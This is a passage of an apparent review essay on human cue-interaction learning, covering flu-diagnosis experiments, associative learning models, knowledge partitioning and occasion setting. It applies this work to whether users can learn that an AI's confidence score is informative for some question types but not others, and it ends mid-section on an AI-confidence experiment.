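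The same expectation could make exceptions harder to learn. In a 1971 study, also in Holzworth's bibliography, P. M. Miller asked clinicians, statisticians and students to predict exam results from three cues. The clinicians and students did worse when the cues' names conflicted with their real correlations, even though Miller had told all the participants what the correlations were. The name "confidence" is similarly misleading for a type of case where an AI's score carries no information.

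Participants in the flu experiments also saw every pattern of symptoms equally often, but an unreliable case type may be rare. Holzworth describes a 1972 experiment in which M. Bauer varied how often 144 undergraduates saw each of two cues. The students underestimated the validity of the less frequent cue and overestimated that of the more frequent one.

### Extra cues

Interactions get harder to use as a task becomes more complex. In 1980 Edgell gave 176 women tasks with three cues, and Holzworth reports that they used single cues most, combinations of two cues less, and combinations of all three least.

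Adding irrelevant cues also reduced performance in a 1973 experiment by Castellan with 595 undergraduates, which Holzworth summarises. The effect was stronger when the relevant cue was only moderately valid, and it shrank over 400 trials but didn't disappear. The experiment tested single cues, but it matters here because a description of a real case contains many details unrelated to whether an AI is right.

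People often rely on a single cue when it is enough. In a 1974 experiment by David Stockburger and James Erickson, one group of 16 undergraduates could use any of four cues, some combination of them or the whole pattern. According to Holzworth's summary, they relied mainly on the most valid cue, or perhaps on the best two together. A second group of 16 performed worse. They had to learn whole patterns because no single cue or smaller combination was informative.

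In four experiments from 1995 that Holzworth summarises, Edgell and Robert Roe found that people used a combination of cues less when a cue outside the combination was also informative. When the informative cue was part of the combination, they used the combination as much as when no single cue was informative. This result is more encouraging for users of AI confidence, because an AI's score would be part of the combination they have to learn, so its own validity need not distract them from the interaction.

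### Interactions that appear late

People also make less use of an interaction that begins after they have started learning. In a 1983 experiment in Holzworth's bibliography, Edgell gave 56 undergraduates 480 trials with one informative cue. An interaction was present from the start for some of them and began after trial 120 for others. The second group learned the interaction but used it much less than the first.

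Edgell then tested 100 more people, introducing the interaction after 40, 80, 120 or 200 trials. The loss was the same in every group. Having fewer trials left can't explain the loss, because people in the 40-trial group still had 440 trials to learn the interaction. Edgell and Morrissey found the same pattern in 1987, in five experiments with 446 undergraduates.

The closest parallel to these experiments is an update to an AI system that makes its confidence less informative on one type of question. People who had used the earlier version might adjust less than new users would. The experiments are less similar to the case of a user who meets a new type of question, because Edgell's participants had already seen all the patterns before their meaning changed.

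### Salience

How much people use a cue also depends on which visual feature it is. Edgell and colleagues tested this with figures that varied in colour (red or blue), size (larger or smaller) and shape (circle or triangle). Earlier work had found that people used these three cues equally when only one of them mattered. When two mattered at once, each with a validity of .2 and with no interaction, 118 students used them unequally, with average weights ranging from .06 for size to .16 for colour.

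For another 121 students, Edgell and colleagues reversed which disease each value pointed to. The two diseases were called X and O, and the circle had originally pointed to O. After the reversal, the weight on shape fell from .15 to .04 when colour was the other relevant cue, and from .13 to .03 when size was. The weights on colour and size did not change significantly. The faint resemblance between a circle and the letter O still made a large difference after hundreds of trials.

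The weight people put on a combination of cues also varies with the cues involved. In the simpler tasks of the 407-student flu experiment, it ranged from .05 to .09, and Edgell and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the differences. They call salience a major confound in this kind of research. This confound makes it hard to defend a single number for how much people underuse interactions, and it is a reason to test the actual display that AI users will see.

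### Numerical cues

An AI's confidence score is a number, so experiments with numerical cues are closer to it in one respect. In a 1969 study that Holzworth summarises, Shirley Summers and two colleagues asked four groups of 16 undergraduates to judge the age of simulated blood cells from two visible features. Each group learned one relation between the features and age. In a multiplicative relation, for example, one feature makes a bigger difference when the other has a high value. Participants tended to start with a straight-line rule, but over 640 trials most came to match their group's relation.

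Results like this may reflect curved relations as well as interactions. In a 1980 experiment, also in Holzworth's bibliography, Barbara Mellers had 94 undergraduates predict a number from pairs of numbers. She varied separately whether the cues added together and whether the relations were straight lines. The students made accurate predictions much sooner when the cues added and the relations were straight. In the other tasks, their predictions also eventually took the form of the true relation.

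People sometimes learn a multiplicative rule more easily than an additive one. They did so in Kyunghee Koh's 1993 experiments, which Holzworth summarises, where they had to produce a response whose correct duration depended on the length and tilt of a line. Only 15 students took part across the three experiments, and judging lines and durations may work differently from reading numbers.

Colin Camerer's 1981 dissertation examined interactions in which one cue reverses the direction of another's effect. According to Holzworth's summary, people could learn these reversals but applied them inconsistently, which made their predictions less accurate. Goldberg's clinicians seem to have had the same problem. Camerer also found that the names of the cues, and the beliefs those names evoked, were crucial to learning a reversal at all.

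### Interactions that people can put into words

Some interactions are easier to describe than others. In *Configural Learning depends on Task Complexity and Temporal Structure*, Menghi and Penny (2019) showed 60 people pairs of shapes with three to seven sides each, making 25 possible pairs. Participants predicted sun or rain, with feedback, for 250 trials per task. The right answer was sun if the shapes had the same number of sides in the simple task, or if their sides added up to ten in the complex task. Outcomes were probabilistic in both tasks.

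The two rules have the same logical structure. Each picks out five of the 25 pairs, and identifying those pairs requires looking at both shapes. Replacing the number of sides on one shape with ten minus that number turns one rule into the other. Yet 28 of the 60 participants could state the simple rule afterwards, and only one could state the complex rule.

Average accuracy was between 61 and 64 percent in the simple task and between 55 and 61 percent in the complex one, depending on the order of the trials. People who could state a rule were more accurate. Menghi and Penny don't report the highest possible accuracy, so it's unclear how much of either interaction people learned.

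Trial order mattered most in the complex task, where accuracy was 61 percent when each pair's appearances were bunched together and 55 percent when they were spread evenly. Nobody in either group could state the complex rule, so bunching may simply have made recent answers easier to remember.

Research on category learning, where a rule can often classify every case correctly, offers further evidence that interactions are not always what makes learning hard. *Causal Models and the Acquisition of Category Structure*, by Waldmann, Holyoak and Fratianne (1995), describes a classic 1961 study by Roger Shepard and colleagues. People found it easier to learn a category that depended on whether two features matched than one that required at least two of three features. The matching rule was easier even though it is an interaction and the other rule only requires adding, but it also has fewer relevant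 features.

Prior knowledge can reverse which kind of category rule is easier to learn. Waldmann and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by William Wattenmaker and colleagues in which people learned to tell house painters from construction workers. Without a hint, people found it easier to add up typical features than to learn a combination of features. The combination became easier when they were told that some painters work indoors and others outdoors. This helped them see why working inside went with working all year, and working outside with taking the winter off.

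### Inability or underuse

People can learn interactions between cues. They have done so with coloured figures, numbers, blood cells and descriptions of people, and the effect is too consistent to be an accident of one task. The best evidence to the contrary is the flu experiment with verbal symptoms, where weights on the combination stayed between .00 and .03 after 400 rounds of feedback. That result shows only that people failed with one set of symptoms and one amount of practice.

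The evidence for underuse is stronger, but a low weight on a combination doesn't always indicate a problem with learning. In the simpler flu tasks, participants who ignored the interaction were no less accurate when judged against the feedback. The configural indicator tasks are a fairer test because the single cues and the combinations were equally valid and contributed equally to accuracy. In the 407-student experiment by Edgell and colleagues, the weights in these tasks averaged .17 for the cues and .12 for the combinations. People still used the interactions less, but the gap was much smaller than in the simpler tasks.

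People can also make the opposite mistake and use interactions that don't exist. In a 1987 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Robert Meyer had 176 people learn a rule for judging the quality of a new kind of product. They judged configurally even when the true rule was additive. Menghi and Penny describe a 2018 study by Katherine Duncan and colleagues in which about half of the participants learned a separate answer for each pattern, although adding up the cues would have been enough. An AI user could likewise conclude from a few memorable errors that the AI's confidence is unreliable on some type of question where it is in fact reliable.

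## How learners could represent an interaction

A person who learns from feedback could store a value for each cue, a value for each combination of cues, or memories of past cases. What they store would affect whether and how quickly they discover a slope difference, such as a confidence score that is informative on one type of case and worthless on another.

### A weight for each cue

The simplest account comes from research on conditioning in animals. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that each feature of a situation has a weight, and that an animal's expectation is the sum of the weights of the features present. After each outcome, those weights change in proportion to the error:

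Δv = r × (λ − Σv)

Here Δv is the change in each weight, λ is the outcome (say 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong), Σv is the sum of the weights and r is the learning rate. The original rule also lets the rate vary with the feature's salience and with the outcome. Gluck and Bower (1988) explain in *From Conditioning to Category Learning* that engineers had already devised essentially the same rule for training simple neural networks.

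The rule can handle a level difference, because an unreliable type of case can simply have a lower weight. It can't handle a reversal. Suppose these are the chances that an AI is right:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | .9 | .1 |
| Low score | .1 | .9 |

The expectations for a high score on type A and a low score on type B add up to the sum of all four weights. So do the expectations for a high score on type B and a low score on type A. The two totals must therefore be equal, but the true totals are 1.8 and .2. The rule's closest fit is .5 in every cell.

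If the score is merely uninformative on type B, with .5 in both cells, the rule converges to .7 for a high score and .3 for a low one, regardless of type. This matches the learner in the flu example who never noticed cue 2.

### A weight for each combination

Gluck, Bower and Hee (1989), in *A Configural-Cue Network Model of Animal and Human Associative Learning*, kept the rule but added a unit for each pair of features. "High score on type A" has its own weight, which adds to the weights for "high score" and "type A".

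To work through a few updates with simple numbers, suppose the AI is always right when the score is high on type A or low on type B, and always wrong otherwise. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1. All weights start at 0, and the learning rate is .1, about ten times the rate Gluck and colleagues used.

| Case | Outcome | Sum of weights | Error | Change to each active weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
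| High, type A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +.100 |
| High, type B | −1 | .100 | −1.100 | −.110 |
| Low, type A | −1 | .100 | −1.100 | −.110 |
| Low, type B | 1 | −.220 | 1.220 | +.122 |

In the second case, "high score" still has its weight of .1 from the first, so the error is slightly bigger than 1. After four cases, the changes to each single feature's weight have almost cancelled out, leaving all four weights between −.01 and .012. The weights for the pairs are .1, −.11, −.11 and .122, which all have the right sign.

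The model learns interactions more slowly than single cues. Each update affects three units, one each for the score, the type and the pair. The expectation therefore changes by three steps for an identical case, by one step for a case that shares only the score or only the type, and not at all for a case that shares neither. The effect of the score is the difference between high-score and low-score cases, so it moves by (3 + 1) − (1 + 0) = 3 steps. The interaction is the difference between the two diagonals of the table, so it moves by (3 + 0) − (1 + 1) = 1 step. If all four kinds of case are equally common, the model learns the average effect of the score three times as fast as the interaction.

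At a learning rate of .01, the learner therefore learns half of the score's effect in about 90 cases and half of the interaction in about 280. With ten equally common types of case instead of two, these take about 125 and 1,400 cases, because each pair of score and type occurs in only one case in 20.

The number of units can also grow too large. Three features with two values each need 26 units to cover every value alone and in every combination, and ten such features need 59,048. Gluck and colleagues therefore limited combinations to pairs, which cuts the number for ten features to 200.

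This model can explain why people learn interactions slowly, but not why their learning stops early. Given enough cases, the model's weights come to match the whole interaction, whereas the participants in the flu experiments levelled off far below that.

### Whole patterns and remembered cases

Pearce proposed in 1987 that animals learn about whole patterns rather than their parts. What they learn about one pattern carries over to others to the extent that the patterns are similar. In *Flexible Configural Learning of Non-Linear Discriminations and Detection of Stimulus Compounds*, Glautier, Menneer and colleagues give this similarity as c²/(xy), where c is the number of features two patterns share and x and y are the numbers of features in each.

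A high score on type A and a high score on type B share one feature out of two, so their similarity is 1/4. By the same arithmetic as before, an update moves the score's effect by 1 and the interaction by 1/2. Pearce's account predicts that people learn the score's average effect twice as fast as the interaction when there are two types of case, and six times as fast when there are ten. The configural-cue model predicts three times as fast with two types and eleven times as fast with ten.

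A third kind of model assumes that people remember individual cases. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, describes a network that stores every training case and links each one to the possible answers. A new case activates the stored cases according to their similarity:

similarity = exp(−c × Σ aᵢdᵢ)

In this model, dᵢ is the difference between two cases on feature i, aᵢ is the attention paid to that feature, and the constant c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Scores can be quantities, so experience with a score of 90 percent also affects what the learner expects at 88 percent.

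ALCOVE uses error correction to adjust both the links and the attention. If a user pays no attention to the type of case, they can't tell a high score on type A from a high score on type B, so they can't learn the interaction. With two equally common types and attention held fixed, the user learns the interaction ((1 − s)/(1 + s))² times as fast as the score's effect, where s is the similarity of two cases that differ only in type. The more attention the user pays to type, the smaller s is. This ratio is one ninth when s is .5 and about two thirds when s is .1.

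Kruschke and Johansen extended ALCOVE to create RASHNL, a model in which attention is limited and shifts rapidly, and learning rates fall over time. They report that it accounts for why people make less use of information introduced after a delay, like the interactions that appeared late in Edgell's experiments.

### Choosing what to attend to

In 1973 John Castellan and Stephen Edgell proposed a model in which the learner stores no cases. On each trial, the learner considers the base rate, each cue and each combination of cues, and guesses whether attending to each one would lead to the right answer. The learner repeats these guesses until exactly one item seems promising, then looks at that item and chooses an answer by a similar process.

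After enough practice, the chance that an item seems promising depends on z, the share of cases in which its best use gives the right answer. The chance that a learner settles on the item is proportional to z/(1 − z), which is 2.3 for an item that gives 70 percent accuracy and 9 for one that gives 90 percent. The model therefore predicts that people use an interaction more when it improves their accuracy.

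For a score that follows the flu table, the score and type together give 70 percent accuracy, no better than the score alone. The model's final utilization weights are .21 for the score and .09 for the combination, although both have a validity of .2. For the full reversal in the first table of this section, only the combination helps, and its weight is .37, close to its validity of .4. A user could therefore keep underusing a slope difference, however many cases they saw, as long as the difference never changed which answer was more likely to be right.

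Edgell and colleagues tested this model and RASHNL on their first flu experiment. The table shows average weights for the simple tasks, where size changed the validity of one cue, and for the configural indicator task, where size determined which of two cues to use.

| | Simple: cue | Simple: combination | Indicator: cue | Indicator: combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | .16 | .055 | .16 | .11 |
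| Hypothesis model | .21 | .09 | .18 | .12 |
| RASHNL, equal saliences | .14 | .11 | .12 | .11 |

The hypothesis model correctly predicted that participants would use the combination more in the indicator task than in the simple tasks, without any parameters fitted to their answers. The full pattern of symptoms allows 90 percent accuracy in the indicator task and 70 percent in the simple tasks, so the model predicts that people will attend to it on about 40 percent of trials in the indicator task, compared with about 18 percent in the simple tasks.

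RASHNL has nine adjustable parameters, including a salience for each cue. Edgell and colleagues set the three saliences equal because earlier participants had used colour, shape and size equally when only one of them mattered. With equal saliences, no values of the other parameters produced the right difference between the tasks. Unequal saliences could produce it but would contradict the earlier result.

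I​t is worth knowing that Edgell helped to create the winning model.

 

The model also can't explain why participants hardly used the combination when the symptoms were words, because it makes the same predictions however the cues appear. To account for salience in later experiments, Edgell and colleagues estimated how much attention people paid to each item of information. The model then fit the data very closely, but they had used six free parameters to match eight response rates in each condition, and the estimates formed no sensible pattern.

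RASHNL did better on a different prediction. In RASHNL, salience has an effect because cues compete for attention, so it shouldn't matter when there is only one cue. Edgell and colleagues gave 78 students a single cue with a validity of .25. The average weight was .24 whether the cue was a salient difference in size or a less salient difference in shape.

### Tasks with a perfect rule

Tasks in which the cues completely determine the outcome make some accounts easier to rule out. In negative patterning, each of two cues predicts the outcome when it appears alone, but the two together predict its absence. Separate weights can't produce this, because two positive weights add up to more than either one. Adding a unit for the combination solves the problem, for example with weights of 1 for each cue and −2 for the pair.

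In a biconditional discrimination, the outcome follows the pairs AB and CD but not BC or AD. The outcome follows each cue half the time, so only the pairs predict it. This is a version of the fully reversed confidence score with no exceptions. Melchers, Shanks and Lachnit (2008), in *Stimulus coding in human associative learning*, review ample evidence that people can learn both kinds of task, so separate weights can't fully explain how they learn.

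People still find biconditional tasks hard. *Transfer of associability and relational structure in human associative learning* (Livesey, Don and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which participants predicted which allergic reaction a patient would have after eating two foods. For some pairs, one food determined the reaction, and for others only the combination did. Participants were consistently less accurate on the second kind. In all, 37 of 191 people failed to reach 60 percent accuracy on one or both kinds by the end of the first stage, and guessing would have given 50 percent.

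But in a 1961 study by Shepard and colleagues, people found a matching rule easier than a two-out-of-three rule, even though separate weights for each feature are enough for the two-out-of-three rule and not for the matching rule. The study compared six ways to sort eight figures into two groups of four. The figures differed in three features, such as shape, colour and size. In Type I, one feature determines the group. Type II is the matching rule, which uses two features and makes the third irrelevant. Type VI requires all three features. In Types III, IV and V, one feature gives the right answer for most figures but not all. Type IV is the two-out-of-three rule.

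In *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning*, Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated the study with 120 students. The students took an average of 44 trials to master Type I, 85 for Type II and between 122 and 134 for Types III to V, and Type VI was the hardest.

ALCOVE accounted for 95.5 percent of the variation in the learning curves, and the configural-cue model for 87.5 percent. The configural-cue model also wrongly predicted that Type III would be easier than Type II, because Type III has more pairs of features that always indicate the same group. When Nosofsky and colleagues switched off ALCOVE's ability to learn what to attend to, its fit dropped to 85.3 percent and it also predicted the wrong order. People apparently find Type II easier because they can ignore one feature. An AI user may benefit less from ignoring features, since a real case has many details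 to rule out before the relevant one stands out.

The configural-cue model did better on an experiment by Douglas Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel. Students in the experiment found it easier to learn groups that required combinations of features than groups they could tell apart by weighting each feature separately. Gluck and colleagues reproduced this order of difficulty with a version of the model that included units for pairs of features. A version with units for single features and whole patterns, but not pairs, got the order wrong.

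### Switching between parts and wholes

Perhaps no single account is right for all learners, because people can change how they learn. Melchers and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Williams and Braker in which participants learned which lamps made a machine work. One group first solved a problem that they could treat as adding up the effects of individual lamps, while the other solved a problem that required learning combinations of lamps. Both groups then learned that the machine worked with lamps A and X but not with B and X. When tested on single lamps, the first group expected A to work more often than B, while the second group guessed.

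Practice with combinations might simply have made later learning worse. To check, Melchers and colleagues ran a further study with negative patterning as the new task, where learning about combinations should help. People who had practised on combinations learned it better than people who had practised on separate parts. But Mehta and Russell, in an experiment described by Glautier and colleagues, included a control group and found that practice with parts had impaired learning. They did not find that practice with combinations had helped.

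Glautier and colleagues found a similar difference. After training on a biconditional task, people wrongly predicted the outcome on 26 percent of trials when two cues appeared together, compared with 48 percent after training on a task that separate weights could solve. But the groups were small, and the comparison excluded the 9 of 19 people in the biconditional group and 4 of 18 in the other who had failed the first task. The remaining biconditional learners may just have been better at this kind of problem.

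Livesey and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing cues within the same person. Participants learned new biconditional problems faster when the foods in them came from earlier biconditional problems, but only in the first quarter of the new training. The benefit came from people who had done well in the first stage.

These results suggest that early experience could affect how users learn about an AI's confidence. Someone who does well by relying on the score alone for the first few hundred cases may be slower to notice a type of case where the score fails. Practice on cases where the answer depends on the combination of score and case type might help, but the evidence so far comes from tasks with rules that always hold, and the benefit may be brief.

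## Learning a separate rule for each context

When a label or colour marks the context, many people learn a complete rule for each context and switch between the rules, using each without reference to the others. Psychologists call this knowledge partitioning. It is some of the best evidence that people can learn context-dependent relations from feedback.

### A context that selects a rule

Suppose an AI's confidence score predicts correctness on medical questions but not on legal ones. Someone who learns combinations of cues forms an expectation for each pair, such as "high score on a legal question". Someone who partitions learns one rule for medicine ("trust higher scores more") and another for law ("ignore the score"). The subject of the question can determine which rule to use even if it doesn't predict whether the AI is right, as in a pure slope difference, where the AI is equally accurate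 on both subjects.

These two learners can give identical answers to familiar cases and differ only on unfamiliar ones. Suppose every legal question so far has had a score between 50 and 70 percent, and the next has a score of 95 percent. The partitioning learner applies its legal rule and ignores what scores of 95 percent have meant in medicine, while a learner with a single body of knowledge would also draw on the medical cases. Experiments on partitioning therefore end with a test that presents cases in a context where participants have never seen them.

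Partitioning also changes how fast people should learn. In the configural-cue model, people learn the average effect of a score faster than its interaction with the type of case. If they learn a separate rule for each context, and the contexts are equally common, they should learn both at the same speed. But experience in one context doesn't help in another, so a user who sees 200 cases spread evenly over ten contexts has only 20 cases from which to learn each rule.

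### Splitting a curve

In 2002 the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, with Michael Kalish and S. K. Ngang, taught people a U-shaped relation between wind strength and fire speed, based loosely on bushfires. A fire can creep uphill against a light wind blowing down the slope. As the wind strengthens, the fire slows, then starts to move downhill, faster and faster.

Each case had the label "back-burn", which is a fire that firefighters light in the path of the main fire to starve it of fuel, or "to-be-controlled". Most cases on the falling half of the curve were back-burns, and most on the rising half were to-be-controlled fires. The labels were unnecessary, because wind speed alone determined the answer.

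In a simplified version of the task with straight lines, the fire's speed falls from 20 to 0 as the wind rises from 0 to 20, then climbs back to 20 as the wind reaches 40. The right answer at a wind of 30 is 10, but someone who had seen only the falling half would probably extend it and answer 0. In the actual experiment, people who had learned both halves responded much like control groups who had learned only one, and the label determined which half they extended.

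People did not learn a separate rule for each context when the relationship was an increasing straight line, which they learned very quickly, but they did when the line was decreasing. Users expect an increasing line from an AI's confidence score, so they may start with a single rule and see no reason to add a second. However, the experiment doesn't show that people would miss a real difference between contexts, because the same line applied in both and separate rules would not have helped.

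*Population of Linear Experts* (2004) proposes that people split any complex task into parts and learn a separate rule for each. It predicts that one person's answers to the same repeated question will cluster around several values, and three experiments supported this. If AI users behave the same way, someone unsure which rule applies to a case might trust the AI heavily on one occasion and hardly at all on the next, so their average level of trust would describe neither response.

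### How many people partition

*Context-Gated Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization* (2003) reports four experiments in which people sorted items into two categories. Yang and Lewandowsky (2004) followed these with two more in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, using rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a vertical bar inside them.

Figures in a middle band of the possible combinations belonged to category A, and figures on either side of the band belonged to category B. During training, figures near the upper edge of the band had one colour and figures near the lower edge had another. Half the figures of each colour belonged to each category, so colour alone did not predict category, but it did show which edge of the band was relevant.

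In the test, each figure appeared in both colours. In the conditions of the 2003 and 2004 experiments where partitioning occurred, roughly a third of participants partitioned completely. They judged every figure by the edge that went with its colour, even if the figure lay far beyond the other edge, so changing the colour could change their answer. A slightly larger group used both edges and ignored colour. The strategies of the rest were unclear.

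The share of learners who partition depends on the task. In later experiments with the same layout but different figures, 14 of 100 successful learners partitioned completely, 17 did so in only one of the two contexts, and 58 used the true boundaries throughout. No reliable sign of partitioning appeared when the figures were plain rectangles and people learned quickly.

Yang and Lewandowsky found that ALCOVE, the model that stores past cases, could not reproduce partitioning, but a model called ATRIUM could, because it also learns rules and which one to apply in each context.

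Yang and Lee found a similar split between learners in *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, where people predicted the position of a target that moved in a wave. When a context cue was systematically linked to the movement, some people came to rely on it and others did not, although performance during learning was good.

The outcomes in most of these tasks followed fixed rules, whereas a confident AI is only probably right. *Knowledge Partitioning in Multiple Cue Probability Learning* (Little and Lewandowsky, 2006) tested partitioning with uncertain outcomes. The relevant cue was how much of a figure was shaded, and the figure's colour was an irrelevant context. Each of the two experiments had 20 participants.

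| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Figures in training | 4 | 8 |
| Partitioned by colour | 9 people | 6 people |
| Ignored colour | 10 people | 6 people |
| Not in either group | 1 person | 8 people |

People who partitioned chose category A more often as shading increased in one colour, and less often as it increased in the other. In effect, they had learned two opposite slopes from probabilistic feedback. A user has a smaller difference to learn when an AI's score is uninformative on one type of case. The samples were small, though, and the grouping included only people who had learned the training probabilities accurately.

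These experiments are more encouraging than the flu experiment with verbal symptoms, in which people hardly used combinations. Labeling the case type beside an AI's score could help some users learn a separate rule for a type where the score is unreliable, though others would probably ignore the label.

The laboratory conditions were also unusually favourable, with two contexts, both common and each marked on the screen. Because colour was irrelevant in Little and Lewandowsky's task, their results also show a risk that users who see topic labels may develop different rules for topics on which the AI's score means the same thing.

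### Experts and bushfires

Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, found that people who predict bushfires professionally made judgments that depended on context. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors when the two main predictors, wind and slope, pointed in opposite directions. In a second study, their predictions for such fires depended on how the problem described the fire.

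Experts expected a fire to spread with the wind if it was one to bring under control, but expected an identical fire to go uphill against the wind if it was a back-burn. The physics is the same for both, so the experts were right in one context and wrong in the other. Novices' predictions did not depend on the context in this way.

The experts' habit is reasonable on average. Firefighters tend to light back-burns when winds are light and slope matters more, while most fires that need controlling are driven by wind. But because the type of fire predicts its direction, experts could have predicted the direction directly from the label instead of using the label to choose between two rules. The study is therefore less clear evidence of partitioning than the experiments with coloured figures.

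A case label beside an AI's score could create the same ambiguity. If the AI is usually worse on scans from one hospital, a user may learn to distrust all its answers on those scans, including the confident ones that are reliable. The user would then be mistaking a difference in slope (how much accuracy changes with the score) for a difference in level (average accuracy). A researcher would have to compare the user's reliance on high and low scores within each hospital to tell whether the user had learned how the score works there.

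### Occasion setting

A related idea in conditioning research is occasion setting, in which one stimulus signals whether another will lead to an outcome. For example, food might follow a tone only if a light came on first. The light doesn't predict food by itself, but it indicates whether the tone does.

Timing can affect what animals learn about such a signal. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a computer model of conditioning, describes experiments in which an outcome followed a target stimulus unless a second stimulus was also presented. When the two appeared at the same time, the second stimulus became a direct signal that the outcome would not occur. When it came before the target, it changed how the animals responded to the target but did not become a direct signal itself. If people respond similarly, showing the type of case before the AI's score might help them interpret the score. But animal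 experiments are weak evidence for this, and the order may matter less when a user can easily look back at the label.

An occasion setter's effect can also extend to new stimuli. Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings (2012), in *US specificity of occasion setting*, trained rats with two lights. One light signalled when a sound would lead to sucrose, and the other when a different sound would lead to oil. They then paired the lights with other sounds that the rats had learned separately. The rats responded more when the light and the new sound had both been associated with the same food. Remembering the original light-and-sound pairs would not by itself produce this result, though rats might also generalise between similar patterns.

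Rules that depend on context can have several layers. In the human experiments in *Ambiguity drives higher-order Pavlovian learning*, an outcome occurred when stimulus J came before stimulus K, but not when either appeared alone. When a third stimulus, T, came before J and K, the outcome did not occur. AI confidence can also be layered, as with the models whose overconfidence in Tamil depended on the kind of question.

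People can use a contextual signal to change a whole set of responses at once. In an experiment in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, 49 participants learned the best response to each of several stimuli, and the best responses changed from time to time. The colour of the stimuli indicated which set of responses applied, but nobody told the participants this. They adapted to changes sooner with the colours than without them, and were more accurate even on the first trial after a change, before any feedback could have alerted them.

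A label that users have learned to interpret could therefore prevent mistakes as well as help explain them. Without a label, a user who moves from a reliable type of case to an unreliable one notices the change only after getting some answers wrong.

### Contexts without labels

People can sometimes respond to a context even when nothing marks it. In *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* (Peck, Lu and Rissman, 2026), 50 people watched a stream of 1,600 pictures of objects. Certain pictures tended to follow certain others, but many of these pairings changed between two contexts, which alternated every 100 pictures. Participants got no feedback on the pairings and didn't know there were two contexts. Afterwards, they chose the right next picture more often than chance in both contexts, and most showed no conscious awareness of the pairs.

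For another 50 people, a black or white border around each picture identified the context. Their accuracy on the context-dependent pairs differed from the first group's by an estimated 0.4 percentage points. The border may have been too subtle, or unnecessary because the preceding pictures already revealed the context. Even in the test, each question began with six pictures from the relevant context.

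This could help an AI user whose cases arrive in batches, such as a claims assessor who handles storm damage for a week and then car accidents. It is much less likely to help when unreliable cases are scattered among reliable ones, because the previous case is then a poor guide to the next. The border result also shows that adding a visible label does not guarantee any benefit.

### After learning a fairly good rule

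An AI's score usually works well enough that people learn to rely on it before they discover its exceptions. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000), in *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, created a similar situation with another bushfire task. Sixty students predicted whether fires would spread uphill or with the wind. They saw the wind speed, the slope and the type of fire, and received feedback on each prediction.

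The type of fire gave the right answer for 12 of the 16 training fires. No other single cue did better than chance. Wind and slope together gave the right answer every time, but only through a curved relation. Like the AI's score, the type of fire is a useful predictor whose exceptions depend on other details of the case.

One group of 20 never received an explanation. Another saw a diagram of how wind and slope combine from the start, and a third saw it only after 152 training trials. All the groups then had another 152 trials. The table shows the percentage of fires they classified correctly in tests without feedback.

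| | New fires that fit the simple rule | New exceptions | Familiar exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After 152 trials** | | | |
| No diagram | 91% | 18% | 74% |
| Diagram still to come | 91% | 15% | 55% |
| Diagram from the start | 84% | 45% | 71% |
| **After 304 trials** | | | |
| No diagram | 91% | 28% | 84% |
| Diagram after 152 trials | 91% | 28% | 80% |
| Diagram from the start | 93% | 38% | 94% |

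People who saw the diagram late did the same on new fires as people who never saw it. Both groups got 28 percent of new exceptions right, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because they were still applying the simple rule. Even the group that had the diagram from the start seems to have drifted towards that rule with practice.

The last column shows that users' performance on familiar cases can overstate what they have learned. By the end, participants had seen each training exception 16 times and had memorised most of the answers, but they had not learned what made those fires exceptions. An AI user could similarly remember several of the AI's confident mistakes and still be misled by the next one. Memorised exceptions would also be less useful in practice than they were here, because real cases rarely repeat exactly.

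A second experiment with 60 people replaced the diagram with a display that worked out the combined effect of wind and slope for each fire. Participants were about 95 percent correct while they could see it. Those who received it halfway through followed it immediately, but went back to the simple rule when the researchers removed it for the test. They were then 64 points more accurate on new fires that fitted the rule than on new exceptions, compared with 68 points before they had seen the display.

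In a third experiment, showing people the explanatory diagram from the start did help. The correct relation best described the answers of 17 of the 30 people who saw it, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not.

### When people change their rule

Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that the resistance comes from blocking, an effect in conditioning where people and animals learn little about a second cue if it appears alongside one that already predicts the outcome. The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains this effect because, if a high score already has a weight of 1 and the AI is right, the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the weight of any new cue stays at 0.

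This works only while the old cue gives the right answer. Participants who were about to see the diagram still got 45 percent of the familiar exceptions wrong, so there were errors left to learn from. However, the researchers withheld the exceptions from the first 24 trials of each half, so the simple rule was always right just after the diagram appeared. People might have adapted more if the exceptions had returned immediately.

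*Error-driven knowledge restructuring in categorization* (Kalish, Lewandowsky and Davies, 2005) reports three further experiments on when people change rules. People switched only if their old rule was causing errors and someone had also pointed out an alternative.

People who start with a fairly good rule may not always need the alternative pointed out. They can learn an interaction between features from feedback, at least when it is as simple as "same or different". Lewandowsky and colleagues describe an unpublished 1993 study by Stephen McKinley and Robert Nosofsky in which a single feature gave the right category for 75 percent of items. Checking whether two other features matched gave the right category every time. People began with the single feature but had discovered the matching rule by the end of training.

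Familiarity seems to help too. In *Ad hoc category restructuring*, participants learned to sort seemingly arbitrary words into groups that also matched meaningful categories. When the researchers named those categories at the end of training, participants stopped sorting the way they had learned and switched to a different approach.

Users are therefore most likely to learn where an AI's confidence score is unreliable if those cases have a simple description, such as "handwritten forms". A user who has relied successfully on the score for months may still ignore a warning about such cases until some of them go wrong. Without a warning, users may remember the individual errors they see but not notice that the forms were handwritten.

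## Whether users adjust their trust in AI confidence by type of question

People can learn from feedback that an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. There is much less evidence that they can learn this separately for different types of question. No experiment seems to have tested whether they can learn that an AI's scores are informative for one type of question but not for another.

### When the score means the same for every case

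Li and Steyvers had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour was most common among moving dots. Each participant watched the dots for one second, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, chose "correct" or "wrong", and got immediate feedback. The colours were in fact equally common, so only the score was useful. Half of the AI's answers were right.

Each participant worked with one of four versions of the AI for 50 trials. The typical scores below are medians of the distributions that produced the scores.

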